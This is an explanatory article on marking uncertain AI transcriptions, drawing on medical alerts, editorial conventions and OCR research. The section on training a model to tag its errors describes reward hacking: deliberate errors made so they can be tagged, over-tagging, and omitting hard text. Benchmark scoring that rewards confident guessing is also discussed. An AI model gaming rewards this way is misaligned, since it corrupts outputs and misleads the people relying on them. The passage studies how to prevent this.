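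Medicine has a similar convention. In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, Bahamonde (2026) argues that medical notes separate what a doctor observed, inferred and verified, and that AI hallucinations make these hard to tell apart. Abridge, which makes an AI scribe, separately evaluates whether the transcript supports each claim in a note and how serious an error would be. One of its categories is for reasonable inferences that nobody stated in the conversation.

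The objection therefore holds for a single decision when the prior fits and the reader uses the probability as given, but not when people will count the outputs, combine them with other knowledge or cite them as a record. The log-odds shift or a similar measure can help answer the second question. Together, the two questions give the following policy.

| | The evidence settled the output | The evidence did not settle the output |
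|---|---|---|
| A check is worth its cost | Flag it and ask the reader to look again | Flag it and send the reader to another source |
| A check is not worth its cost | Do not flag it | Flag it only if the output will serve as a record, enter a count or be combined with other evidence |

In the lower right cell, nobody needs to act on the flag straight away. It only has to stay with the output so that a later user can see it.

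### Names, numbers and words that reverse the meaning

Because L depends on the content, a single confidence threshold for a whole document makes little sense. The table applies the cost rule to four kinds of content, using invented losses and a $0.50 check that catches 90% of errors.

| Content | Cost of an unnoticed error | Flag when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Modernised spelling in a reading aid | $0.10 | Never worth a check |
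| An ordinary word in a search index | $2 | 28% |
| A date in an archive catalogue | $20 | 2.8% |
| A dose in a medical record | $200 | 0.28% |

Names, numbers, dates and doses should be flagged at a lower level of doubt for two reasons besides the harm an error could cause. Gardella and colleagues note that context does less to determine names and dates, so they are more likely to be invented or substituted. A proofreader is also less likely to catch these errors from the surrounding text, since a sentence with the wrong surname or year usually reads just as well.

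Negations need a low threshold too, because losing one can reverse the meaning, as when "not allergic to penicillin" becomes "allergic to penicillin". Software that skips function words because they depend little on the image would therefore need an exception for "no", "not", "never" and "without".

Some of these items may also be easier to check. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes, had a panel check possible errors in their notes. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected dose errors and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, both of which a reviewer can settle by looking at the text. For omissions and other categories that call for judgement, the confirmation rate was only a seventh to a fifth of the rate for dose errors. The difference may partly reflect how many suspicions were correct to begin with, so these rates do not directly estimate d.

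A modernised edition for casual readers does not need a flag on each changed spelling, because the editor can state once at the front that the spelling is modern. A linguist studying historical spelling would need to know about every change, so the same transcription may need flags for one use and not for another. Even in the edition for casual readers, each changed name or date should be flagged, because the change affects more than spelling.

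### How people respond to frequent alerts

The cost rule treats each flag separately, but readers give each one less attention when there are many. The best evidence comes from software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* counted 850,672 medication alerts in one record system in 2023, and staff overrode 98% of them.

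A clinician can be right to override a warning. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already tolerated the drug. Override rates are therefore high both because clinicians ignore warnings and because many warnings are unnecessary.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*). A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and responses to new reminders did not decline over time. The study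 did not randomly assign reminders, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the effect.

If a similar drop applied to flags on a page, adding a low-value flag could do more harm than good. Suppose a page has one flagged dose, and checking it prevents an expected loss of $9. A second flag, on a doubtful place name, prevents at most another $1 of expected loss but makes the reader 30% less likely to check the dose, which adds back $2.70. The findings on repetition also suggest flagging an illegible surname once per document instead of all 20 times it appears.

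The effect of an alert also seems to depend on what it requires of the reader. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at a Shanghai hospital. The share of prescriptions stopped was 0.99% when the alert was only a reminder, 54.2% when doctors had to either revise the prescription or write down a reason, and 96.91% when they had to revise it. The differences between these figures overstate the effect of the requirement itself, because the alert levels covered different kinds of problem and the last figure is high almost by design.

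The content of the alerts mattered too. The Shanghai system stopped 67.77% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists tightened the rule for children's doses of a nasal spray, and alerts about it rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. The system stopped 22% of all flagged prescriptions in March and 40% in May, although the share fell to 33% by December. Doctors can evidently respond well to a large number of alerts if each one identifies a specific error that they can fix.

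Clinicians can also keep accepting targeted alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the acceptance rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024.

These systems check prescriptions against medical rules, whereas a flag on AI output expresses doubt about the output itself. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested such flags on 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions with an AI's help. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. For one group, the software shaded each word according to how low a probability the model had given it. This group agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no shading,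 and their answers were no more accurate.

One possible explanation is that participants assumed the unshaded words were reliable. The shading came from token probabilities, which can be high for a wrong answer, so many false statements probably had little or no shading.

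## What a flag should contain

Highlighting a word shows that it is doubtful but not why. A pharmacist who sees a highlighted "10" cannot tell whether to reread the page or phone the prescriber. Editors of damaged ancient inscriptions and manuscripts have a similar problem, because their readers need to know which letters survive and which the editor supplied.

### How editors mark damaged text

Editors once used brackets and other signs in conflicting ways. In 1931, classical scholars meeting at the University of Leiden agreed on a common system for inscriptions and papyri, now known as the Leiden Conventions. A dot under a letter marks it as unclear. Square brackets enclose lost letters that the editor has restored, and dots inside the brackets stand for lost letters not restored. Round brackets expand an abbreviation, and angle brackets add letters that the original writer left out by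 mistake. IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions* applies the system to an online collection of inscriptions, with a few changes for web display.

EpiDoc's *Ambiguous Characters (Leiden underdotted)* (2024), part of a guide to encoding ancient texts for computers, reserves the underdot for a letter whose traces can be identified only from context. In one example, "Ṭ[rai]ani", a form of the name Trajan, the T is unclear, the editor restored "rai", and "ani" is legible. A single mark of doubt on the whole word would hide these differences.

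Editors also record the size of a gap, which limits what the missing text could have been. The database papyri.info treats any figure above eight letters as approximate, even when the editor's notation looks exact.

The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) maintains a standard for recording these distinctions in a form software can process. TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources* discusses a manuscript page of Old Norse poetry on which rubbing has damaged the last three letters of the word "daga". The table shows how an editor could encode the word, depending on how much they can read. The last row adapts the standard's treatment of a gap in the next line.

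| What the editor can read | TEI markup | Leiden |
|---|---|---|
| All the letters, despite the damage | `d<damage>aga</damage>` | daga |
| The last three letters, with some doubt | `d<unclear reason="damage">aga</unclear>` | dạg̣ạ |
| Only the "d", but a scholar has conjectured the rest | `d<supplied reason="rubbing" resp="#finjon">aga</supplied>` | d[aga] |
| Only the "d", and the editor leaves a gap | `d<gap reason="illegible" quantity="3" unit="letter"/>` | d[...] |

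Inside the tags, the `reason` attribute gives the cause of the problem, `cert` gives the editor's confidence, and `resp` identifies the person responsible for the reading, in this case the scholar Finnur Jónsson. When an editor fills a gap from another copy of the text, `source` identifies that copy. If there is no `source`, readers following TEI should assume that the responsible person supplied the words. A flag on an AI output should make the same distinction, because a date copied from another page of the file has better support than one the model supplied only because it is common.

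TEI's *Certainty, Precision, and Responsibility* adds probabilities and alternative interpretations. In one example, "Essex" has a 60% chance of being the place and a 40% chance of being the Earl. The markup can also make one judgement depend on another, so that if the first "Essex" is the place, the second is too. This would be useful when a model guesses an illegible surname once and then repeats it 20 times, since every repeat depends on the first guess.

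The system also works for sound. The TEI reference page for *&lt;unclear&gt;* covers both illegible and inaudible words and lists background noise as a suggested reason.

### A record for an AI output

AI transcriptions often use brackets without a fixed meaning. *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition* (Cohen, 2025) includes Gemini 3 Pro's transcriptions of three historical letters, which use square brackets for layout labels, a doubtful word, an alternative reading of a name, expanded abbreviations and an explanation of who somebody was. Software could not use these brackets to identify which words were guesses.

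The notes below the first transcription were more useful. They included three possible readings of one name, "Davis", "Davin" and "Savin", and a warning that the writing around "occasionally [try]" was hard to read. Cohen calls the transcription perfect, but the "[try]" is probably just the end of "occasionally", which seems to run over two lines, in which case the brackets marked a real error.

A fixed list of statuses would remove the ambiguity. Most of them correspond to the marks that editors already use.

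| Status | When it applies | Leiden | TEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The evidence settles the text | No mark | No tag, or `damage` |
| Read with doubt | The evidence favors the text but does not settle it | Underdot | `unclear` |
| Inferred from context | The text comes from the prior or from another source | Square brackets | `supplied` |
| Unreadable | The evidence is illegible and the output offers no text | Dots | `gap` |
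| Input missing | The system received no relevant evidence | No equivalent | No dedicated element |

"Inferred from context" is the easiest status to leave out. *AI Approaches to Handwriting Transcription*, a Carleton student project, uses prompts that specify "[illegible]" for unreadable text and "[?text]" for uncertain text. The prompts prohibit inferring missing text, so they include no mark for text the model infers anyway.

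A human editor knows which characters she supplied, but a model may not reliably identify the ones it supplied. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), by a professional editor of historical letters, reports that Gemini 3 Pro did not seem to identify doubtful words readily. Where possible, software should therefore assign the status from a measurement such as the log-odds shift.

The next table shows a complete record for the unreadable digit (Case A) and the faint digit (Case B) in the prescription example. The page details and calibration tests are invented.

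| Field | Unreadable digit | Faint digit |
|---|---|---|
| Span | The "1" in "10 mg" | The "1" in "10 mg" |
| Status | Inferred from context | Inferred from context |
| Source region | Page 1, line 3, with the digit's coordinates | Page 1, line 3, with the digit's coordinates |
| Competing readings | "10" at 95%, "40" at 5% | "10" at 79%, "40" at 21% |
| Support from the page alone | None for either reading | 5 to 1 for "40" |
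| Calibration of the confidence | Tested on 1,000 prescriptions from other clinics with an unreadable first digit | Not tested on faint digits |
| Basis of the inference | 95% of prescriptions for this drug are for 10 mg | The same prescribing rate, which outweighs the ink |
| Model and version | Name, version, prompt and date | Name, version, prompt and date |
| Next step | Ask the prescriber | Look at the digit, then ask the prescriber if it is still unclear |

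The faint digit should have the status "inferred from context", even though some of its ink survives. The ink looks more like "40", and the model wrote "10" only because of the prescribing rate. If it had written "40", the right status would have been "read with doubt".

A flag should report the support from the page in its own field because readers often have information that the model lacks. Suppose the pharmacist knows that this patient has taken 40 mg for years, and puts the odds of another 40 mg prescription at 9 to 1. The faint digit multiplies those odds by 5, to 45 to 1, or 98% for "40". The model's 79% for "10" would mislead her because it includes a prescribing rate for patients in general. With the unreadable digit, her odds stay at 9 to 1. Both calculations assume that the model's assessment of the ink is correct, so she should still look at the page.

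The calibration field should describe the material used in the test, since a figure from other clinics may not apply to the clinic using the model. Recording the model version helps with later corrections. If an archive discovers that one version swaps the names of countries, it can find every page that version transcribed.

Readers do not need to see all of this at once. The pharmacist's screen could show "[1]0 mg: first digit unreadable, 10 mg is the usual dose, ask the prescriber", and the pharmacist could click to see the rest.

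### Whether highlighting helps people find errors

Most software that marks doubtful text uses only the span and the confidence. Experiments on this simpler kind of flag have had disappointing results.

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 native German speakers corrected speech transcripts while the recordings played. Each person corrected one transcript with no words underlined, one with about 4% underlined and one with 13–21% underlined. On average, they reduced the word error rate by 47% with no underlining, 48% with the lighter underlining and 45% with the heavier, and these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

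When 4% of the words were underlined, participants were more likely to correct an error if it was underlined. They did not correct more errors overall, so the underlines may have drawn attention away from other errors. But participants could not replay the audio, and people who can stop to check a doubtful word might benefit more.

The confidence scores behind the underlines were also poor at identifying errors. Kuhn and colleagues tested nine speech recognition systems on 90 English recordings. They used the best confidence threshold for each transcript, which a real user could not know in advance, but the scores still missed between 36% and 64% of the errors, and roughly half of the words they flagged were correct. At Whisper's rates, a transcript with 30 wrong words would have 16 of them underlined and 14 unmarked, with about 18 correct words also underlined. These figures exclude words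 that the system omitted, which have no confidence score.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of highlighting AI-written code. Thirty programmers had ten minutes for each of three short tasks, and each task came with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model. One solution had no highlights, one highlighted the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one highlighted the tokens that people were most likely to edit. To predict the edits, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same code.

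| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens that participants changed | The same tokens changed without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | – | – |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 65% | 47% |

People worked significantly faster when the flags marked likely edits than when they marked low-probability tokens, but the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Low probabilities often marked places where the code could correctly continue in several ways, such as the name of a new variable. A transcription has only one correct text, so a low probability should be a better warning there, but it still missed many errors in the speech results.

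The likely edits were close to an answer key, because other people had already corrected the same code. The experiment therefore suggests that accurate highlights help, but it isn't evidence that software can produce them for new material. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a general version on the corrections that users make, but that version would miss the errors that users miss. If nobody notices that a model has replaced one plausible surname with another, the training data will contain no correction.

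Highlights also cannot mark missing text. One of the coding solutions failed to handle a special case, and some participants in every group submitted it without fixing this. TEI's `gap` element avoids this problem because it has no content and marks a point in the text. A flag record should likewise allow an empty span, so that a transcript can show where the software may have dropped a sentence.

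Some evidence suggests that a fuller flag works better. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a system that ranks the doubtful parts of a long AI answer and gives each one an explanation and possible responses. The 18 participants checked answers more efficiently and reported a lower workload with the fuller system. The study is small, and it tested several changes together, so it does not show which of them helped.

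### Choosing the unit and the form

A flag can mark a character, a word, a line or a page. Villavicencio and colleagues tested word-level shading, a confidence number for the whole answer, and a confidence number for each step of its reasoning. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, but the numbers did not, and no format made people's answers more accurate. People who saw a number for each step opened the links provided for checking on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no confidence information. The step-by-step numbers may have made people feel that the answer had already been checked.

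This comparison does not isolate the effect of the unit, because the word-level shading came from token probabilities and the other numbers came from the model's own statements. The programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study disliked a single score for a whole piece of code because it did not help them find errors. Some suggested marking blocks of code that each do one task.

For a transcription, it makes sense to record the smallest doubtful span but display the flag on the unit the reader will use. Only one digit of the prescription is in doubt, but the pharmacist acts on the dose, so the flag should cover "10 mg" and point to the digit. A flag on a whole page suits a missing image or a general warning about faded ink. When one water stain affects several lines, TEI's `group` attribute can link the damaged stretches, so software could show a single warning for all of them.

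The form of the flag also depends on its use. Software needs a number to sort and filter outputs, but the programmers almost unanimously rejected exact percentages on screen as hard to interpret. Many liked shading of varying strength. However, colour is inaccessible to some readers and is lost in plain text.

The programmers also wanted a reason, which a short phrase can give, but its wording matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. For a document, a phrase such as "first digit unreadable" is direct and doesn't depend on the model's tone.

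The hardest choice is between a gap and a marked guess. A guess makes a damaged page searchable and often saves the reader work, but some readers will copy it without its mark. A gap avoids this, but readers can misinterpret an unexplained one. For an ordinary word in a letter, a bracketed guess is usually better. For a dose, the main text could read "[first digit unreadable]0 mg", with the guess kept in the record. If the digit is faint, "10 or 40 mg" would be safer than either reading alone.

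### Linking a note to its recording

The record can give the source region as a link. Some AI scribes link each sentence of a clinical note to the part of the consultation that supports it. The speech recogniser timestamps each word of the transcript, and the scribe stores which passages correspond to each sentence of the note. The doctor can then select a sentence and hear the recording from the start of the corresponding passage.

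A link to the audio shows the doctor where to check a sentence, but it doesn't show that the sentence is right. An AI scribe that invented "no masses found", as in the Ontario tests, could still link the sentence to the start of the examination. A doctor who saw the link but didn't play the audio might then trust the sentence more. If the software chose the link afterwards by searching for similar words, the link doesn't even show what the model used when it wrote the sentence.

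The link should lead to the audio as well as the transcript. If the speech recogniser misheard the name of a drug, the transcript will contain the same wrong name as the note and appear to confirm it. The audio also has to remain available, because the note can't be checked against a deleted recording.

A link to a single passage cannot show that something was never mentioned. "The patient did not mention chest pain" depends on the whole recording, whereas "the patient denied chest pain" should link to a specific question and answer. If the scribe finds no passage that supports a sentence, it should mark the sentence "inferred from context" instead of linking it to the nearest match.

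### Content credentials for altered photographs

Photographs need a different kind of provenance because people share them without the original. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for content credentials, which are signed records of a file's history.

When a camera or editing program saves a photograph, it can attach a manifest that records what the program did, whether it used generative AI and which earlier files it started from. The program also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file's contents change, and signs the manifest with a digital certificate. Software that opens the photograph later can recompute the hash and check the signature.

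A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular certificate signed the manifest and that nobody has altered the signed content since. It does not prove that the manifest is complete or that the scene was real. A missing credential proves very little, because most photographs never had one.

A credential on the "unmasked" image from Minneapolis could have identified the original photograph and recorded that an AI system edited it. It could not have shown whether the generated face looked like the agent. A general label such as "edited with AI" would be too vague, since the AI invented only the lower half of the face. The C2PA standard allows a manifest to specify which regions changed, so an image editor could mark the lower half as generated. Image-viewing software would then need to display that region, because few people will open the manifest.

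### How flags get lost

Even a careful flag is useless if it disappears before the next person reads the text. Patrimonium's *EpiDoc Converter* turns Leiden-style text into TEI markup. It cannot process dotted letters, so its instructions tell users to replace them with ordinary ones in texts from one database before converting. For texts from two other databases, they tell users to delete any remaining question marks. Without its dot, the doubtful T in "Ṭ[rai]ani" looks as certain as the legible letters, even though TEI has an element for this kind of doubt.

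Copying and search indexing can also remove a flag. Text pasted into a plain-text form usually loses its colour, and a link may turn into ordinary words. A screenshot of a photograph is a new file without the original's manifest. Search indexes usually drop brackets and dots so that a search for "Traiani" will find the damaged name, and the results may then show the name without any sign of damage.

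Summaries can be worse because the loss of a flag is harder to trace. A language model might summarise "[1]0 mg, first digit unreadable" as "the patient takes 10 mg". If another system then reads the summary, it sees no flag, and nothing prompts anyone to check the original page.

One remedy is to separate the record from its display. EpiDoc stores the editor's distinctions in markup and leaves the choice of brackets or other signs to the display software. A search engine can likewise index the plain word but keep a pointer to its record, so that the results show the doubt. UNF DHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, a digital humanities project's guidelines, treats tags for unclear text as a permanent part of the transcription and uses separate comments for temporary concerns. An AI system should not store its flags as comments, because other software may remove them.

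Markup disappears when someone copies only the visible text, so important flags should also appear in plain characters. "[1?]0 mg" survives most copying, although a program that expects a number may reject it. In a database, the value and its status should be separate fields that the software exports together. For photographs, C2PA allows an invisible watermark that can help software find the manifest if someone removes it from the file.

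For summaries, software can pass each value together with its status and check that the summary keeps both. A statement that combines several values should have a status no stronger than that of its weakest essential value. For example, a daily total calculated from a guessed dose is also a guess, even if the number of tablets is legible.

A correction should add to the record instead of erasing it. If the pharmacist phones the prescriber and confirms 40 mg, the main text can change to "40 mg", with a note that gives her name and the date and cites the prescriber as the source. The record should still show that the first digit on the page is unreadable. Anyone who later compares the text with the page will know that the dose came from the phone call.

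## Getting a model to flag its own guesses

Separate software can flag an output by measuring how much the image contributed to it. Having the model mark its own guesses as it writes would be simpler, because the flags would be in the text from the start. Models seldom do this well without special training, partly because of how developers score them.

### Why models guess

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with even a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Developers who want high scores on such tests will tend to produce models that guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring is why invented answers survive the training meant to remove them. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no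 credit for "I don't know".

The usual transcription scores have the same flaw. Word error rate counts "[illegible]" in place of an unreadable word as one substitution, the same as a wrong word, while a lucky guess adds no errors. Character error rate is worse, because replacing one unreadable digit with "[illegible]" counts as 11 edits, while a wrong digit counts as one.

Human preferences add to the pressure on models to sound confident. Many developers train models with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this bias.

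Some guessing begins earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even if the training data contain none. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Names and dates in an archive are similar, since they often follow no pattern a model could use to work them out.

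### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the average score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels and leaves p > t.

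With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining. At 95% the average is +0.5, and at 79% it is −1.1. With t = 0 there is no penalty, so the test again rewards guessing.

This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam, with r = 1 − t. In the earlier dollar example, checking a dose was worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 1 in 360, which corresponds to a penalty of 359 points. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, because harm depends on the application and the user. They would instead test a model at several stated thresholds and check that, at each one, it answers only when it is confident enough. They leave open whether existing models can do this.

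*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies a related idea in training. Its reward combines correctness with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The model is therefore penalized more for a confident error than for a hesitant one.

Neither method would flag the unreadable digit on the prescription. "10" is right 95% of the time, so at t = 0.9 the best policy is to write it, and the Brier score rewards a stated confidence of 95%. Both methods discourage answers that are likely to be wrong, but to discourage a guess that is usually right, the score has to depend on whether the digit is readable.

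### What instructions can and cannot do

The easiest method is to give the model a mark to use for unreadable text and tell it in the prompt that an incomplete answer is acceptable. Instructions to abstain worked almost perfectly for some ambiguous photographs, as described earlier, but failed for galaxies and did not stop models from writing words for unreadable microfilm.

In one example of this failure, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

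A prompt can also cause guessing. Wang and Nalisnick found that even newer VLMs follow instructions so strictly that they often hallucinate. "Give the dose in milligrams" implies that the page contains a legible dose, so a model that follows it literally has to supply one. It is safer to also specify what the model should write if the dose is unreadable.

Even a well-written prompt cannot give the model information about which of its words came from the writing on the page rather than its own guesses. Some of that information may exist inside the model, since Yao and colleagues could predict errors better from its activations than from its stated confidence. Developers can try to train the model to express it.

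### Training a model to tag its errors

In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to keep its guesses but put tags around the doubtful ones. Paper Notes describes the procedure in a summary of the same title.

The researchers ran an existing model on degraded page images and compared its transcriptions with the true text. They put tags around each error without correcting it, and where the model had omitted something, they tagged the nearest word. These tagged transcriptions served as "pseudo-labels", examples of the model's output with its errors marked. They then trained the model on 48,000 pairs of images and tagged transcriptions, along with some clean pages to preserve its accuracy.

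The next stage was reinforcement learning on 107,520 images. For each image the model wrote several transcriptions, a program scored them, and training made the transcriptions with above-average scores more likely. The score was:

reward = (1 − e) + λ × η × e × F

Here e is the error rate, and F measures how well the tags match the errors by combining precision (the share of tagged words that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that are tagged). The researchers gave precision more weight and set λ to 0.9, and η is normally 1. A page with 16% of its words wrong scores 0.84 without tags and 0.984 with perfect ones.

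A model can exploit such a reward by tagging almost everything, which catches every error but makes the tags useless. It can also make errors on purpose to tag them, or leave out a hard passage and put a tag beside the gap. Leaving text out works because missing text next to a tag counts as tagged. To discourage this, η falls to one half when the transcription's length differs too much from the true text's. The table shows what happened when the researchers weakened each safeguard.

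| Training | Tag F1 | Word accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.685 | 83.9% | – |
| No pseudo-labels | 0.009 | 73.5% | Almost no useful tags |
| More weight on recall than on precision | 0.558 | 81.4% | Too many tags |
| λ = 1 | 0.811 | 76.7% | Deliberate errors |
| η always 1 | 0.577 | 78.2% | Missing text |

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. The run with λ = 1 had the highest tag F1 in the table because the model made errors that were easy to tag. A buyer who compared systems on this score alone would choose one that damages the text. The run without pseudo-labels also differed in scoring tags by character instead of by word, which may explain some of its failure.

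Paper Notes states that with λ below 1, an extra error always lowers the reward, even if the model tags it perfectly. That holds if the quality of the tags stays the same, but adding an error that is easy to tag can improve it. Take a 100-word page with ten errors and no tags, which earns 0.90. If the model adds an eleventh error and tags it, F rises from 0 to 0.33 and the reward to 0.92. The trained model probably did not exploit this much, because its accuracy was almost the same as the untagged comparison model's 84.0%.

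### What a tag score of 0.685 means for a reader

Guan and colleagues tested the model on Blur-OCR, a benchmark they built from Project Gutenberg books. It has 2,048 test images degraded by noise, blur, textures, covered areas or reduced resolution.

| System | Tag F1 | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged by entropy | 0.410 | 84.0% |
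| Ensemble of five models | 0.491 | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 83.9% |

The three commercial models are from 2024 and 2025 and had no training on these tags, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could learn to do. The comparison with entropy is fairer because it uses the same underlying model.

The trained model had a recall of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.685, which imply a precision of about 0.77. In 1,000 words of such degraded text, roughly 161 would be wrong. The model would tag about 100 of those, along with about 30 correct words. A reader who corrected every tagged word would still miss about 61 errors, or one in every 14 untagged words. The tags are a good guide to where to start checking, but an untagged word still needs checking if it matters.

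The reward also sets a high threshold for tagging. By the formula for F, adding a tag raises F only if the word's chance of being wrong exceeds F ÷ 1.25. The model's precision and recall imply an F of about 0.73, so the threshold on a typical Blur-OCR page is about 58%. Under this reward, a word with a 40% chance of being wrong should be left untagged, whereas under the earlier cost rule, a dose with a 0.28% chance of being wrong should be checked. An archive that needs a lower threshold for doses would have to change the reward and retrain the model, or use probabilities as well.

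The score may not carry over to real archives, because all the damage was artificial and the test images resemble the training images. Many Project Gutenberg books are probably also in the base model's training data, so its prior may be right more often on them than on private letters.

Guan and colleagues trained the model to tag text that it would probably get wrong, regardless of how legible the text is. If the model can complete a blurred word correctly from context, it should leave the word untagged. The unreadable prescription digit would therefore go untagged, because "10" is usually right.

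### Training a model to mark what the page does not show

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses legibility as the criterion instead. On a damaged nutrition label, the VLM Qwen2-VL-7B gave the carbohydrate content as "54.1g". The model trained in the paper wrote "5[occluded].1g", which keeps the legible characters and shows where one is missing.

The training data sort characters into three groups. The model should copy clear characters, copy and mark partly hidden ones that a person could recognise, and leave out those that nobody could recognise. In the published example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden "e" and a completely hidden "ti". The model should leave a gap for "ti", although any reader of English could supply the letters.

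For one part of the data, the researchers checked whether a damaged character was visible by cropping it out of the page and showing it to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. When the models disagreed, human experts decided. Cropping is sensible because a model that sees only the character cannot infer it from the rest of the word. It does not help when both models make the same mistake, because no person then reviews the label.

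The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples in which other models reasoned about damaged text. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer. Rewarding only clear characters reduced the score on unclear ones from 61 to 44.

The paper's benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test questions about documents such as identity cards, receipts and invoices. The trained model averaged 58.1%, compared with 30.2% for GPT-4o and 35.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reinforcement learning contributed about 6 points of the trained model's score. The model's results on ordinary text-reading tests hardly changed.

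The size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-4o scored only 22.8% on fully legible characters, which is hard to believe as a measure of how well it can read them. It probably lost many points by failing to sort and mark characters in the format that the trained model had learned. The paper also lists identical scores for the small and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which looks like a copying error and makes it hard to measure the improvement over the original model.

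Lee and colleagues point out that the damage in KIE-HVQA hides characters without changing them. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model fills in hidden characters, and a model that does well on it could still change a legible "prbolem" to "problem".

The table compares the two criteria with the penalty rule on the prescription example, supposing that each method works as intended.

| Case | Penalty rule, t = 0.9 | Tags for likely errors | Marks for illegibility |
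|---|---|---|---|
| A: unreadable digit, "10" at 95% | Answers "10" | "10", no tag | Leaves out the first digit and marks the gap |
| B: faint digit, "10" at 79% | Abstains | "10", usually no tag | Marks the first digit as partly hidden |
| C: clear 4, "40" at 91% | Answers "40" | "40", no tag | "40", no mark |

Only marks for illegibility catch Case A, but they discard useful inferences, such as the "ti" in "Beautiful". An archive might prefer a model that fills the gap and marks the letters as inferred, as editors do with square brackets. Combining the two methods could produce such a model, which would mark letters that are illegible and keep its guess in the text.

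Some inferences also rest on other parts of the same image. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) blurs text in scientific figures, and in one condition the rest of the figure still reveals the text. If a line's colour identifies a blurred legend label, a capable model should work out the label. Such evidence is a better basis for a reading than a prescribing rate, but a rule based only on the blurred characters would not distinguish between them.

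### Interventions inside Whisper

Researchers have also tried to stop Whisper from inventing text when nobody is speaking. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) traced much of this invented text to a few attention heads in the decoder, the part of the model that writes the text. Whisper large-v3 has 20 heads in each decoder layer. The researchers switched them off one position at a time and found three that contributed most to invented text on city noises.

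Switching off all three heads reduced the share of clips with invented text from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. The researchers then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts. This reduced invented text to 15.5% of clips, with a word error rate of 2.19%. When they retrained the whole decoder on the same noise, invented text almost disappeared, but the word error rate rose to 100%, apparently because the model had learned to write nothing.

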